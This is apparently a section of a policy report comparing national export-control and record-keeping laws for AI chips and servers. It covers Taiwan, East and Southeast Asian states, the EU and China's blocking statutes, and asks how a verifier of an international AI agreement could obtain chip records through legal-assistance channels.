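Article 27 of Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act sets a prison term of up to five years for exporting strategic goods to "restricted regions" without permission. The ministry decides by public notice which regions are restricted and for which goods. China is restricted only for twelve categories of equipment for making semiconductor wafers (許 2026, *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*, reporting for Taiwan's public broadcaster). The notice did not list chips, so Article 27 did not apply to exporting them to China.

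中央社's *立委籲修法加嚴晶片輸中 龔明鑫：將重新盤點清單* (2026) quotes a lawmaker who says the list for other restricted regions has more than ten thousand items. It was therefore a crime in Taiwan to send a lithography machine to Shanghai, but not to send the chips that such machines make.

A shipment of listed goods to a place that is not a restricted region for them can still bring an administrative fine of up to NT$3 million under Article 27-2. The fine might apply to a server with eight H100s, if the 64-bit measure puts it on the general list, but probably not to a B300 server. Lin Chin-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, told a hearing in November that Taiwan's list has no counterpart to 3A090, the American category for AI chips (呂, *管制晶片走私中國 應增加罰則並管制軟體*). Exporters also need clearance to sell any goods to the more than 11,660 companies and people on Taiwan's entity list, which has included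 Huawei since 2025 but would not include a new shell company.

Taiwanese prosecutors have still pursued alleged AI server smugglers under other laws. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*, which carries a Bloomberg interview with the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, describes such charges as the only recourse in Taiwan's courts. Officials could also warn sellers that they might be breaking American rules.

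### The ministry's plan and the lawmakers' bill

Two separate reforms would create the missing offense. In the October interview, Kung said that the ministry would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to the controlled list, and that shipping them to China would then be a crime under the existing Act. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* notes that the maximum penalty would be the five years in prison and NT$3 million fine already in Article 27. The ministry would have to list the goods for China specifically, because if they were only on the general list, an unlicensed shipment to China would still bring only an administrative fine.

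Kung tied the plan to the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Taiwan and the United States signed in February 2026. Under the agreement, Taiwan "shall promulgate additional regulatory measures" to prevent the diversion of advanced semiconductors and advanced computing items, as quoted in Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). Taiwan also agreed to align its controls with the American foreign direct product rule, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *What's In the New US-Taiwan "Agreement on Reciprocal Trade"?* (2026).

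The agreement isn't in force. It needs the approval of Taiwan's legislature, where the opposition has a majority. 聯合新聞網's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅* reported that a lawmaker complained on 4 December that the legislature still hadn't received it. The ministry can change the list without waiting for that approval, because the Foreign Trade Act already authorizes it to do so. But Kung declined to give a date, and in November the ministry was still working on the measures.

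An official told the Taipei Times (2025) that the ministry publishes a draft list for 60 days, reviews it in light of industry's comments, and then issues a final notice. The previous revision was at the draft stage in November 2025 and took effect in February 2026. On the same schedule, a draft published at the end of December would take effect around the end of March 2027.

A public draft also gives buyers time to stock up. The Netherlands and Japan announced controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023 but did not enforce them until that summer and autumn. Chinese imports of such equipment reached $5 billion in June and July, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that CSIS cites. AI chips are somewhat different, because American law already forbids most of the sales in question.

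The second reform is a bill from lawmakers including Chung Chia-pin of the governing Democratic Progressive Party. It would write controls on specified chips, wafer materials, parts and equipment going to mainland China into the Act itself, as new Articles 13-2 and 27-3. The maximum penalty would be ten years in prison, with a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million, according to *管得住技術 才守得住矽盾*, an editorial in the Taiwanese business newspaper 經濟日報. The bill would also penalize routing goods through third countries and require the confiscation of illegal gains, 許 reports.

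The legislature's economics committee held a hearing on the bill on 2 November. In mid-November the bill was still before the legislature, and the trade administration had said only that it respected the proposal. The lawmakers need opposition votes to pass the bill.

Several experts at the hearing saw no need for the bill. Lin argued that the ministry could close the gap with a broader notice, and that anything else worth keeping belonged in the existing Article 13. He also wanted fines to depend on the value of the goods, since a buyer in one alleged smuggling scheme had ordered about $2.5 billion of servers. The bill's top fine, around $300,000, is about 0.01% of that sum, so confiscation would matter much more.

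Taiwan held a public hearing on a plan by DPP legislators to restrict exports of chips, semiconductor materials and components to China. Lawyers worried about exporters who don't know that a customer will ship the goods onward. One said that Taiwan's smaller companies would struggle to find out where their buyers send chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *綠委擬限制晶片、半導體材料及零組件出口至陸 台積電低調出席公聽會*. Three TSMC representatives attended the hearing but did not speak.

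For a verifier, the ministry's modest plan might produce better records than the lawmakers' tougher one. Goods added to the strategic list automatically come under the five-year retention rule and the duty to account for their eventual movement. Both requirements come from regulations based on Article 13, so they would not automatically cover goods controlled only under a new Article 13-2. Lin's suggestion to put everything in Article 13 would avoid this problem. Under either reform, prosecutors could open a case because chips went to China without a permit, and would no longer need to find a forged form first.

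### South Korea

South Korea matters to a chip count mainly because it makes high-bandwidth memory. Its Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export strategic items, and exporters must keep the related documents for five years. The trade ministry may demand them, and the customs service can investigate crimes. Exporting a strategic item without a permit carries up to five years in prison or a fine of up to three times the value of the goods. For someone who intends to spread weapons, the limits rise to seven years and five times the value.

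These terms are stricter than Taiwan's, at least on fines, but it is unclear how far they cover memory stacks. According to CSIS, the United States restricted South Korean memory through the foreign direct product rule in December 2024 and raised the possibility of an exemption if South Korea adopted equivalent controls. This suggests that South Korea had no such controls at the time.

If a memory stack isn't a strategic item, the duty to keep records comes from ordinary commercial law. Customs law requires exporters to keep export papers for only three years, so the papers for the memory in the first H100s may already be gone. The Commercial Act requires companies to keep their main books for ten years and vouchers for five. A verifier could probably still learn how much memory SK Hynix sold to a customer in 2022, but perhaps not which packaging plant it went to.

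### Japan

Japanese companies supply much of the equipment and many of the materials that a chip factory needs. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 lets the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry require export licences, demand reports and inspect premises. In 2023 the ministry used the Act to control exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Its control list follows the Wassenaar model for powerful computers and, like that model, misses chips that do little 64-bit arithmetic.

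Japanese customs law requires exporters to keep their records for five years. An unlicensed export can bring up to seven years in prison, or ten if the goods relate to weapons of mass destruction, and companies face fines of hundreds of millions of yen. Japan therefore has adequate means to get records from an equipment maker. Those records mostly show that a factory could make advanced chips, which helps in spotting an undeclared plant but doesn't help much in counting chips.

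### The Netherlands and the European Union

ASML's records are similar, and Dutch officials have more power over them because the government licenses exports of the machines. The basic law is the EU dual-use regulation (2021/821), which applies directly in every member state. It requires exporters to keep records for at least five years from the end of the year of export. The records must identify the goods, the quantity, the exporter and the recipient, as well as the end use and end user if the exporter knows them. Exporters must produce these records when the national authority asks. Dutch tax law separately requires companies to keep their accounts for seven years.

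The regulation's common list also began as a copy of the multilateral ones. In November 2025 the EU added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing circuits to the list, so a company exporting an AI chip from Rotterdam would have to check the chip's technical details against it. Article 9 lets a member state add its own items for reasons of public security. The Netherlands used it in June 2023 to require licences for advanced chipmaking machines that the EU didn't then control.

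Each member state also sets its own penalties. In the Netherlands, an intentional breach is an economic offense punishable by up to six years in prison. Customs officers and fiscal investigators can demand business records under the Economic Offences Act, and deliberately refusing to provide them is an offense. A verifier could use ASML's service logs to see which machines were still running years after the sale, but Chinese law may make it difficult to get an engineer's report on a machine installed in China out of the country.

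### Singapore

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers exports, transhipment and some goods in transit. Singapore Customs issues the permits and can inspect documents, which traders must keep for five years. A first offense carries up to two years in prison and a fine of up to S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater. The maximum fine for a $50 million shipment is therefore $150 million.

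Singapore has no offense aimed specifically at AI chips or at China, but its export control list follows the multilateral ones, so a server with eight H100s probably needs a permit wherever it is going. Tom's Hardware writes that Singapore charged alleged smugglers with fraud and money laundering because it has no law against exporting advanced AI chips to China. But fraud on a supplier may have been easier to prove than a technical breach of the permit rules, especially where the servers' first stop was another Southeast Asian country.

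When police in Singapore are investigating an offense such as fraud, the Criminal Procedure Code allows them to order people to hand over documents the police consider necessary, including people who never exported anything. In a common arrangement, a Singaporean company buys servers and has them shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. Without a suspected fraud, much less would be available about such a deal, because the cargo never passes through Singapore Customs. The company must keep its accounts for five years, but they may show little beyond who paid whom.

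### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia went further than Singapore in July 2025, when its trade ministry announced that exporting, transhipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin would require a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The rule took effect immediately. Exporters must keep their permit records for six years, and the Act empowers the ministry, customs and the police to obtain documents. Penalties include long prison terms and fines of millions of ringgit.

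The legal basis is weaker than the announcement made it sound. The ministry relied on the Act's catch-all provision, which requires 30 days' notice to the authorities for unlisted goods when an exporter knows or has reason to suspect that somebody will misuse them. It said it was still considering whether to add the chips to the strategic list. A trader accused of breaking the rule could answer that he suspected nothing. He could also argue that the Act's "restricted activities" concern weapons of mass destruction and so do not include training a chatbot in China.

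Defense lawyers could also contest the term "US origin." Under ordinary customs rules, a chip that TSMC makes in Hsinchu comes from Taiwan, even if Nvidia designed it in California. The ministry presumably meant American-designed chips, but a court might want that written into the law. Adding the chips to the strategic list, with a technical definition like the American one, would settle both points.

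### Malaysia's disclosure rule for data centers

The permit rule covers chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, so the government can't use it to learn how many are installed there. In November 2026, the week before BIS announced its rule, the trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs (the type of processor that includes Nvidia's AI chips), according to The Vanguard USA. The account is brief and second-hand, and it doesn't give the duty's start date, legal basis or penalty, or specify whether operators must report serial numbers.

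Even so, it is the most promising rule for a chip ledger outside the United States, because it applies to the companies that hold the last record in the chain. Each of the two figures can also be used to check the other. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 10 megawatts can run roughly 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips, before counting the power used for cooling. An operator that reports 8,000 H100s but never uses more than 2 megawatts has idle chips or missing ones.

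When the 2,400 chips in the reported Malaysian smuggling case left for China, the data center's power use could have fallen by as much as 3 megawatts. A drop that size would stand out at a small site, but at a 100-megawatt campus it could look like an ordinary dip in use. A smuggler could also hide it by running cheaper machines in place of the chips. Power readings can be a good reason to send an inspector, but they can't show where the chips went.

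### The United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Indonesia

The United Arab Emirates replaced its law on dual-use goods in 2021. A federal office for control and non-proliferation handles permits for goods on a list that largely follows the multilateral control lists, and unlicensed trade can lead to prison and fines. Corporate tax law requires companies to keep records for seven years. The biggest Emirati data centers depend on American licenses, whose conditions may produce more detailed records than local law does.

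Thailand's main export control statute, which the Department of Foreign Trade administers, dates from 2019 and covers goods for weapons of mass destruction. It is hard to apply to a shipment of AI servers for commercial use. Thai customs officers can still ask for import and export papers, which customs law requires traders to keep for at least five years.

Indonesia has had no comprehensive law on dual-use exports, but its customs law requires importers and exporters to keep their books and supporting documents for ten years and produce them for a customs audit. An auditor could still establish how many servers a Jakarta data center imported in 2023 for years after an American seller had lawfully destroyed its copy of the records. Customs audits exist to collect duties, though, and an importer that paid the right amount has done nothing wrong by reselling the servers later.

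### The states compared

In the table, "some servers" means machines that exceed the multilateral threshold for 64-bit arithmetic, as one with eight H100s probably does. Each penalty is the maximum for an unlicensed export by an individual, unless noted otherwise.

| State | AI chips on the control list? | Records and how long | Who may demand them | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Some servers on the general list; no chips on the China list yet | End-use and export papers for listed goods, 5 years | Trade administration; prosecutors if they suspect a crime | 5 years or NT$3 million, or both, for restricted regions; elsewhere only the fine |
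| South Korea | Some servers; coverage of memory unclear | Strategic items 5 years; ordinary customs export papers 3 | Trade ministry and customs | 5 years or three times the value; more for spreading weapons |
| Japan | Some servers, and much chipmaking equipment | Export books and papers, 5 years | Trade ministry and customs | 7 years; 10 if linked to weapons of mass destruction |
| Netherlands | Some servers and advanced circuits, and ASML's advanced machines | Export records 5 years; accounts 7 | Customs and fiscal investigators | 6 years |
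| Singapore | Some servers | Trade documents and accounts, 5 years | Singapore Customs; police if they suspect a crime | 2 years and S$100,000 or three times the value, for a first offense |
| Malaysia | Some servers; other US chips through the catch-all since July 2025 | Permit records 6 years; data center disclosures announced | Trade ministry, customs and police | Long prison terms and fines of millions of ringgit |
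| United Arab Emirates | Some servers | Tax records, 7 years | Non-proliferation office, customs and tax authority | Prison and fines |
| Thailand | Only if linked to weapons of mass destruction | Customs papers, 5 years | Department of Foreign Trade and customs | Prison for weapons-related exports |
| Indonesia | No comprehensive list | Customs books and papers, 10 years | Customs auditors | Customs offenses only |

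## Laws that forbid handing records to foreign authorities

China can obtain nearly any record that a Chinese chipmaker or data center keeps, and it can forbid the company to show it to foreigners. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, reportedly makes AI processors for Huawei. A verifier could use SMIC's production lot histories to work out how many of those chips exist, much as it could use TSMC's for the H100. Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021, Chinese police and state security officers can demand data to protect national security or investigate a crime, and companies must cooperate. Chinese accounting rules require companies to keep invoices and ledgers for 30 years, compared with the five years for which American exporters must keep records.

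The Chinese state has similar access to data centers. Since 20 August 2026, authorities at the provincial level or above can order a company to hire a certified assessor if its data handling could endanger national security, National Law Review reports. The company must then give the assessor access to its systems, logs and premises. The rules concern data security, but an assessor with that access could also count chips.

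### Permission to answer a foreign request

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without approval from the competent authority. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so a paper invoice counts. Because the ban depends on where the record is stored, it covers an American company's warehouse log in Shanghai but not a Chinese company's receiving log in Johor.

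A company that hands over data without approval risks a fine of RMB 100,000 to RMB 1 million. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach RMB 5 million (about $700,000) and the company can lose its business licence. SMIC could easily pay the fine, but it could not operate without the licence.

Article 36 leaves a gap for disclosure between companies. A Chinese buyer of H200s that fills in an American exporter's questionnaire is giving data to a business, even though BIS can later subpoena the answers from the exporter. Chinese officials might not accept this distinction, since the exporter is asking on BIS's behalf.

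The second statute is the International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law of 2018. Its Article 4 forbids anyone in China to provide evidence or assistance for a foreign criminal case without official consent. If American prosecutors charged a trader in Texas with smuggling servers to Shenzhen, the warehouse that received the servers would need consent before sending them its log, even if it were willing to. The law sets no penalty of its own for violations, but it gives a reluctant company a good reason to refer prosecutors to the Chinese government.

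Casares-Lauritsen's *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives* groups these two provisions with similar ones on personal information, securities and state secrets. The state secrets provisions could matter most to a verifier, because officials could use them to withhold the inventory of any data center that does military work.

### Collecting supply-chain information in China

On 7 April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published Decree 834 on the security of industrial and supply chains. Article 13 directs the authorities to act against anyone who investigates supply chains or collects information about them within China "in violation of laws, administrative regulations, departmental rules, or relevant state provisions", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026). Unlike Article 36, Article 13 applies no matter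 who seeks the information, including a private company.

Commentators disagree about how much the qualifier limits the article. The law firm Steptoe, writing on Mondaq, reads Article 13 as referring to existing data and national security laws without creating a new ban. On that reading, the article doesn't change whether an exporter can lawfully question a Chinese buyer. Jones Day, also on Mondaq, infers from the wording and legislative history that the article mainly targets malicious collection of sensitive information.

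The Strategist's *There's value in supply-chain knowledge. China wants to control it* argues that earlier laws mostly covered what information someone was collecting, while Article 13 also lets officials ask why and for whom, making transparency "permission-based". Squire Patton Boggs' *China's New Supply Chain Security Regime* also identifies a legal risk for routine compliance checks.

The narrow reading fits the text better, but a chip investigator still has reason to worry. The phrase "relevant state provisions" is open-ended, and Jones Day's example of malicious collection is gathering supply-chain data for foreign sanctions. An auditor who works out which Shenzhen companies resell H100s is doing something close to that, since BIS may put those companies on its Entity List. Steptoe expects some Chinese suppliers to become less willing to answer foreign companies' questions, even if no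 one is prosecuted.

The American policy that allows some H200 sales to China depends on exporters questioning their buyers. An exporter that asks a buyer in Hangzhou about its owners and customers is collecting supply-chain information in China. Under the narrow reading, the exporter mainly has to avoid state secrets and protected data, but under the broad reading, asking in order to satisfy BIS could also be a problem.

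China has also claimed wide investigative powers. According to an article on Mondaq, rules that the Ministry of Commerce issued in June to implement the decree let it review documents and inspect sites, including outside China, when it investigates foreign restrictions on Chinese supply chains. Inspections outside China would still need the host state's consent.

### Decree 835 and "improper" jurisdiction

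Six days after Decree 834, the State Council published Decree 835, which is aimed at foreign states that exercise "improper" jurisdiction over Chinese people and companies. The law firm analysis CMS's *State Council Decree 835* sets out the procedure. The Ministry of Justice, together with other departments, decides whether a foreign measure is improper by considering:

- whether it violates international law and the basic norms of international relations
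- whether the foreign state has a sufficient connection to the conduct in question
- whether it harms China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or the rights of Chinese citizens and organizations
- any other factor that should be considered

These criteria give the ministry almost complete discretion. Once it announces that a measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help to. A Chinese company that needs to comply anyway can apply for an exemption, but CMS knew of no public example. Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) reproduces a text in which the announcement is optional and the ban does not clearly depend on it. A cautious company might therefore refuse a foreign order that the ministry has never mentioned.

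The decree provides several ways to enforce the ban. Under Article 13, the Ministry of Justice can issue a prohibition order barring specific people or companies from helping with a specific measure. Anyone who disobeys can be fined and can lose access to public contracts, foreign trade and cross-border data transfers. Article 8 creates a Malicious Entity List for foreign companies and individuals that promote or take part in an improper measure. The government can freeze their assets in China, forbid Chinese companies to deal with them, and apply the same restrictions to companies they control.

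Under Article 14, Chinese companies can sue for compensation if they suffer losses because someone complied with an improper measure. Article 18 adds criminal liability if the conduct is also a crime. Jones Day points out that neither China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 nor the Commerce Ministry's earlier Blocking Rules expressly provided for criminal liability.

By late August 2026, the government had not publicly issued a prohibition order or listed a malicious entity, according to CMS. But the Ministry of Justice had twice declared foreign measures improper, both times blocking demands for records.

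The first case concerned Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners that the European Union was investigating over subsidies. In April 2024 EU officials inspected its offices in Poland and the Netherlands and asked for access to work email accounts, as Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) recounts. The employees worked in Europe, but their emails were on the parent company's servers in China. On 15 May 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) declared the EU's demands improper and forbade anyone to assist with them. It complained that the EU had also pressed Chinese banks for large amounts of unrelated information held in China.

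If the Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese chip distributor kept its invoices on a server in Shenzhen, neither EU law nor Chinese law would excuse it for obeying the other, as Mei (2026) explains in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*. Mei adds that Chinese enforcement would be largely symbolic against a European company with no assets in China. A subsidiary with a parent in China does not have that protection.

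The second announcement, on 19 August, concerned an EU investigation of the Chinese retailer JD.com. CMS notes that the announcement left the EU free to continue the investigation but did not specify which requests for information were improper. A supplier or bank that receives an EU request therefore has to guess whether it may reply.

The Ministry of Justice could use the same procedure against the American rule of November 2026, which makes chip suppliers ask about the checks foreign data centers run on customers and those customers' owners. If the ministry declared the rule improper, a Chinese company renting H100s in Malaysia could not lawfully disclose its owners to the data center. Global Times, a state newspaper, reported in *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* that on 1 December MOFCOM accused Washington of using the rule to interfere with normal cooperation between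 China and other countries, and described this year's Chinese laws as defensive. Global Times did not report that the Ministry of Justice had declared the rule improper.

Steptoe notes that both decrees generally apply in Hong Kong only if specifically implemented there, so a Hong Kong reseller's invoices may be easier to obtain than the same company's warehouse log in Shenzhen.

### The first blocking order and a lawsuit over returned cargo

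MOFCOM has had Blocking Rules since 2021 but first used them on 2 May 2026. Jones Day reports that the order forbade people and companies to recognize, enforce or comply with US sanctions on five Chinese companies. A prohibition order under Decree 835 names its targets and carries heavier penalties than a blocking order, which addresses the general public. The May order was about sanctions and did not specifically forbid anyone to disclose records, but companies can no longer assume that MOFCOM will leave the rules unused.

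A case from the Shanghai Maritime Court shows how a private lawsuit can discourage end-use checks. A Singaporean shipping company was carrying goods for an affiliate of a Chinese manufacturer on BIS's Entity List. The shipping company asked for information on the end users, learned that the goods were going to Venezuela and Nicaragua, and returned the cargo. The court ordered the company to pay about RMB 5 million plus interest, and held that complying with a foreign restriction was no defense under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

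Casares-Lauritsen cautions that this is a first-instance ruling and that the court had a second reason for it, which was that the carrier's contract clauses were unenforceable. But China's highest court has published the case as a model for others. The carrier had to pay because it returned the cargo, not because it asked about it. Still, a carrier has less reason to ask who will use a server if it may be liable for acting on the answer.

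### What European law blocks

The European rules that people usually compare with these laws barely apply to chip sales records. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, European authorities may recognize or enforce a foreign order to disclose personal data only if it rests on an international agreement. A company may still have another lawful ground for sending the data. An invoice for 200 servers may contain a salesperson's name, which the company can black out, but the quantity, price and serial numbers normally aren't personal data.

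The EU blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. The annex lists American sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran, but not the Export Control Reform Act, so a Dutch distributor can answer a question from BIS about H100s without breaching the statute. The EU could add American chip controls to the annex, but it would then be blocking rules similar to some of its own.

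National law can be more of an obstacle. The French statute that the aircraft makers invoked in *Aérospatiale* forbids giving foreign authorities commercial or technical documents as evidence. The ban would cover a French data center's asset register. The maximum penalty for an individual is six months in prison and a fine of €18,000. The only well-known conviction, in 2007, resulted in a fine of €10,000. The statute makes an exception for treaties, so it would not prevent disclosures under an agreement that France had joined.

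The EU's Data Act also requires cloud providers to try to keep foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data stored in the EU, if handing it over would conflict with EU or national law. This rule could protect invoices that a distributor stores on a rented server, but the distributor can still supply its own copies where no other law forbids it.

### Three Chinese banks and a North Korean payment trail

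Blocking laws don't always stop foreign authorities from demanding records. American prosecutors suspected a Hong Kong company of laundering more than $100 million for North Korea, and in December 2017 they demanded records about it from three Chinese banks. Two of the banks had branches in the United States and received grand jury subpoenas. The third had only a correspondent account, an account at an American bank that a foreign bank uses for dollar payments. The Patriot Act lets the government subpoena foreign records related to such an account.

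The banks argued that Chinese law forbade them to comply and that prosecutors should apply to the Chinese government for the records. A federal judge accepted that the laws conflicted but gave more weight to the American interest in stopping payments to North Korea's weapons program. She fined each bank $50,000 a day, and the appeals court in Washington upheld her orders in July 2019 in *In re Sealed Case*.

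At that rate, refusing for a year would cost a bank about $18 million, which a large Chinese bank could afford. The third bank faced a more serious threat, because the US government could order American banks to close its correspondent account, which would cut it off from much of the dollar system. The later proceedings were largely secret, and it is not publicly known whether the banks handed over the files. The case is therefore good evidence that an American court will order a bank to hand over records despite a Chinese prohibition, but weak evidence that the bank will comply.

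Congress strengthened the Patriot Act power in January 2021. The government can now subpoena records on any account at a foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States, and a court can no longer cancel the subpoena solely because it conflicts with foreign secrecy law. Investigators could use these records to find out who paid for a server, but they would still need a shipping list or a receiving log to find out where it went.

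### How American inspectors got the audit papers

The dispute between the United States and China over audit papers ended with American inspectors getting the records. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies whose shares trade in the United States, which requires access to audit papers, the evidence and notes behind an auditor's opinion. For more than a decade China refused the board full access to these papers, citing secrecy and sovereignty.

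In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the US securities regulator to ban trading in a company's shares if the US audit oversight board couldn't inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Roughly 200 Chinese companies were at risk, and the regulator wouldn't have to sue each one to impose the ban.

In August 2022 the board signed an agreement with Chinese regulators that let it choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete audit papers and interview staff. The Chinese regulators would pass on the documents and take part in the interviews. Inspectors could view certain sensitive details but not copy them. That autumn more than 30 of the board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting eight audits by two firms, and in December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. It later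 reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, so the Chinese side had evidently not limited the inspections to good audits.

China had to change little of its law. A 2009 rule had required Chinese regulators to lead any inspection in China. In April 2022 they proposed removing this requirement, and in early 2023 they removed it. China kept its ban on giving securities records to foreigners without government consent, but the government now gave that consent.

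Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave commercial reasons, but leaving also put their future audit papers beyond the board's reach. A state can more easily grant broad access if the companies it most wants to protect are free to leave first.

Chinese companies stood to lose access to American investors by a known date, and their government could prevent this by approving a limited inspection. Its approval meant the auditors didn't have to break either country's law. In the bank case, the judge could increase the penalty for refusing, but complying remained illegal in China because the government hadn't approved it.

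The EU has often reached decisions without the records. In an investigation of subsidized paper in 2010–2011, Chinese banks withheld their loan files. The European Commission substituted less favorable interest rates from elsewhere and concluded that the loans had been subsidies, according to Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026). EU courts accepted this method in several later cases. An unfavorable assumption is enough to set a tariff, but a verifier could not use one to determine how many chips SMIC made.

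The United States would also have less leverage over Chinese chip companies than it had over the companies listed in New York. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019 and SMIC since 2020, so both have already lost much of what Washington could threaten to take away. Cloud companies such as Alibaba still have American shareholders and may want H200 chips, so they would have more reason to seek permission to disclose their records. Data center records would therefore probably be easier to obtain than Chinese chipmakers' records.

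### What China would have to change to join an agreement

If China joined an AI agreement, its government could collect the necessary records under existing laws. The legal changes would mostly concern sending those records to the verifier.

| Chinese law | Obstacle for a verifier | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Approval for each disclosure, if a treaty inspectorate counts as a law enforcement agency | Standing approval for a list of chip records, from one named authority |
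| Criminal judicial assistance law, Article 4 | Consent needed before records become evidence in a foreign criminal case | An agreed rule on whether parties may use ledger records in prosecutions |
| State secrets law | Officials can classify a data center's inventory | A list of facts that parties may not withhold, with view-only inspection for sensitive sites |
| Decree 834, Article 13 | Uncertainty over whether the verifier may collect supply-chain data | An implementing rule that makes collection under the agreement lawful |
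| Decree 835 | The Ministry of Justice could declare a request improper, and companies could face lawsuits for answering | An exemption for requests under the agreement, and protection from lawsuits for those who answer |

China could make most of these changes without repealing anything. Article 36 already requires officials to handle foreign requests according to China's treaties, and Article 4 of Decree 835 allows states to settle competing claims of jurisdiction by treaty. Steptoe expects that inquiries are more likely to be acceptable under multilateral frameworks that China belongs to. The State Council can amend its own decrees, but the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, would have to ratify a treaty that departs from existing statutes.

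The rule on prosecutions would probably be the hardest to negotiate. Suppose a Chinese data center truthfully declares 5,000 H100s that nobody had a licence to sell to it. The verifier needs this figure for the chip ledger, but American prosecutors could use it to look for the smugglers, and BIS could use it to put the operator on the Entity List. Unless the agreement bars both uses, the operator has a strong reason to hide the chips. If it does bar them, the United States will learn of violations but have to build any case from its own records.

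The agreement would also have to deal with the Chinese government refusing to release records. If SMIC doesn't supply its lot histories because the Ministry of Justice has withheld approval, penalizing SMIC would achieve little. The agreement would need to give the government a deadline to answer, perhaps 30 days, after which China itself would be in breach.

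## How one state obtains records held in another

Without such an agreement, a government that wants a record from another country usually has to ask the government there for help. Suppose a verifier needs the sales file of a reseller in Singapore that sold 200 AI servers to a buyer in Malaysia. The file should contain the invoice, a shipping list with serial numbers and the buyer's statement about end use. The reseller won't cooperate, and the verifier has no police powers. States have four established ways of getting such a file: mutual legal assistance, customs assistance, police cooperation and end-use checks. The verifier only wants to complete a count, but states built these channels mostly to investigate offenses.

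### Mutual legal assistance

Mutual legal assistance is a formal procedure in which one state asks another to gather evidence for a criminal case. Only governments can make requests, so the verifier can't use it. The verifier could ask a friendly government to make a request, but that government would need a criminal case of its own.

If the United States had such a case, the Justice Department would send a request to Singapore's Attorney-General, who would decide whether to help and could then ask a court to order the reseller to produce the file. Singapore's Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters Act requires the Attorney-General to refuse if the conduct would not be a crime in Singapore, if the file isn't important enough to the investigation, or if helping would be against the public interest. A buyer who lied to the server maker may have committed fraud in both countries, so a request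 could succeed. If the buyer told the truth and the sale was lawful, the Justice Department would have no crime on which to base a request.

The process is also slow. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests, which were often for emails. Singapore may produce a single invoice faster, but a verifier with hundreds of gaps in its ledger couldn't wait ten months to fill each gap.

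Even if the United States got the file, it could not simply pass it to the verifier. Under the same Act, the requesting state must promise to use the material only for the criminal matter it named, unless the Attorney-General agrees to another use. Mutual legal assistance treaties commonly contain a similar limit.

The treaties differ in scope. The American treaty with Singapore, signed in 2000, covers only drug trafficking, so a request about servers would rely on Singapore's own statute and a promise of similar help in return. The United States and Singapore have also joined the UN convention against organized crime, which can support requests about serious offenses by organized groups. The American treaty with Malaysia, in force since 2009, covers crimes generally, but Malaysia can refuse a request if the conduct would not be a crime there.

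Taiwan's 2002 agreement with the United States also covers crimes generally, and it normally requires help whether or not the conduct is a crime in both places. American prosecutors can therefore ask for a Taiwanese exporter's files even though Taiwan has not made it a crime to send AI chips to China. The unofficial offices that represent the two sides signed the agreement, and a verifier could perhaps reach a similar arrangement with Taiwan if it couldn't join a treaty.

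China's agreement with the United States has been in force since 2001 and formally covers most crimes. China can refuse a request if the conduct isn't a crime under Chinese law, and buying American chips without an American licence is not in itself a crime there. It can also refuse on grounds of sovereignty, security or public policy. In the case of the three Chinese banks, the American courts let prosecutors bypass the agreement partly because they accepted that a request under it was unlikely to produce the records.

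### Customs and police cooperation

A customs assistance agreement lets one customs agency ask another for information about a shipment. Requests go directly between the agencies, often take weeks rather than months, and don't require a prosecution, though they usually require a suspected breach of customs or export law. The agency that receives a request can typically refuse on grounds of national interest or commercial secrecy, and the requesting agency needs consent to use the information for any other purpose.

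The United States has such agreements with counterparts in China, Taiwan and Singapore, but apparently not in Malaysia. In this example, Singapore Customs may have no records to send, because resellers there often have servers shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. Taiwanese customs would have an export declaration, but it might list only the first buyer and omit any resale.

Police cooperation is quicker still. An FBI officer at the embassy can call a contact in the Singapore police and may learn within days who runs the reseller and whether anyone has complained about it. The Singapore police can share what they already have or refuse for any reason, but they can't force the reseller to hand over its records unless they are investigating an offense under Singapore law. Agencies that analyze suspicious payments also exchange information through the Egmont Group, whose members include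 the United States, Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan but not China. Under the group's principles, the recipient needs the sender's consent before passing anything on.

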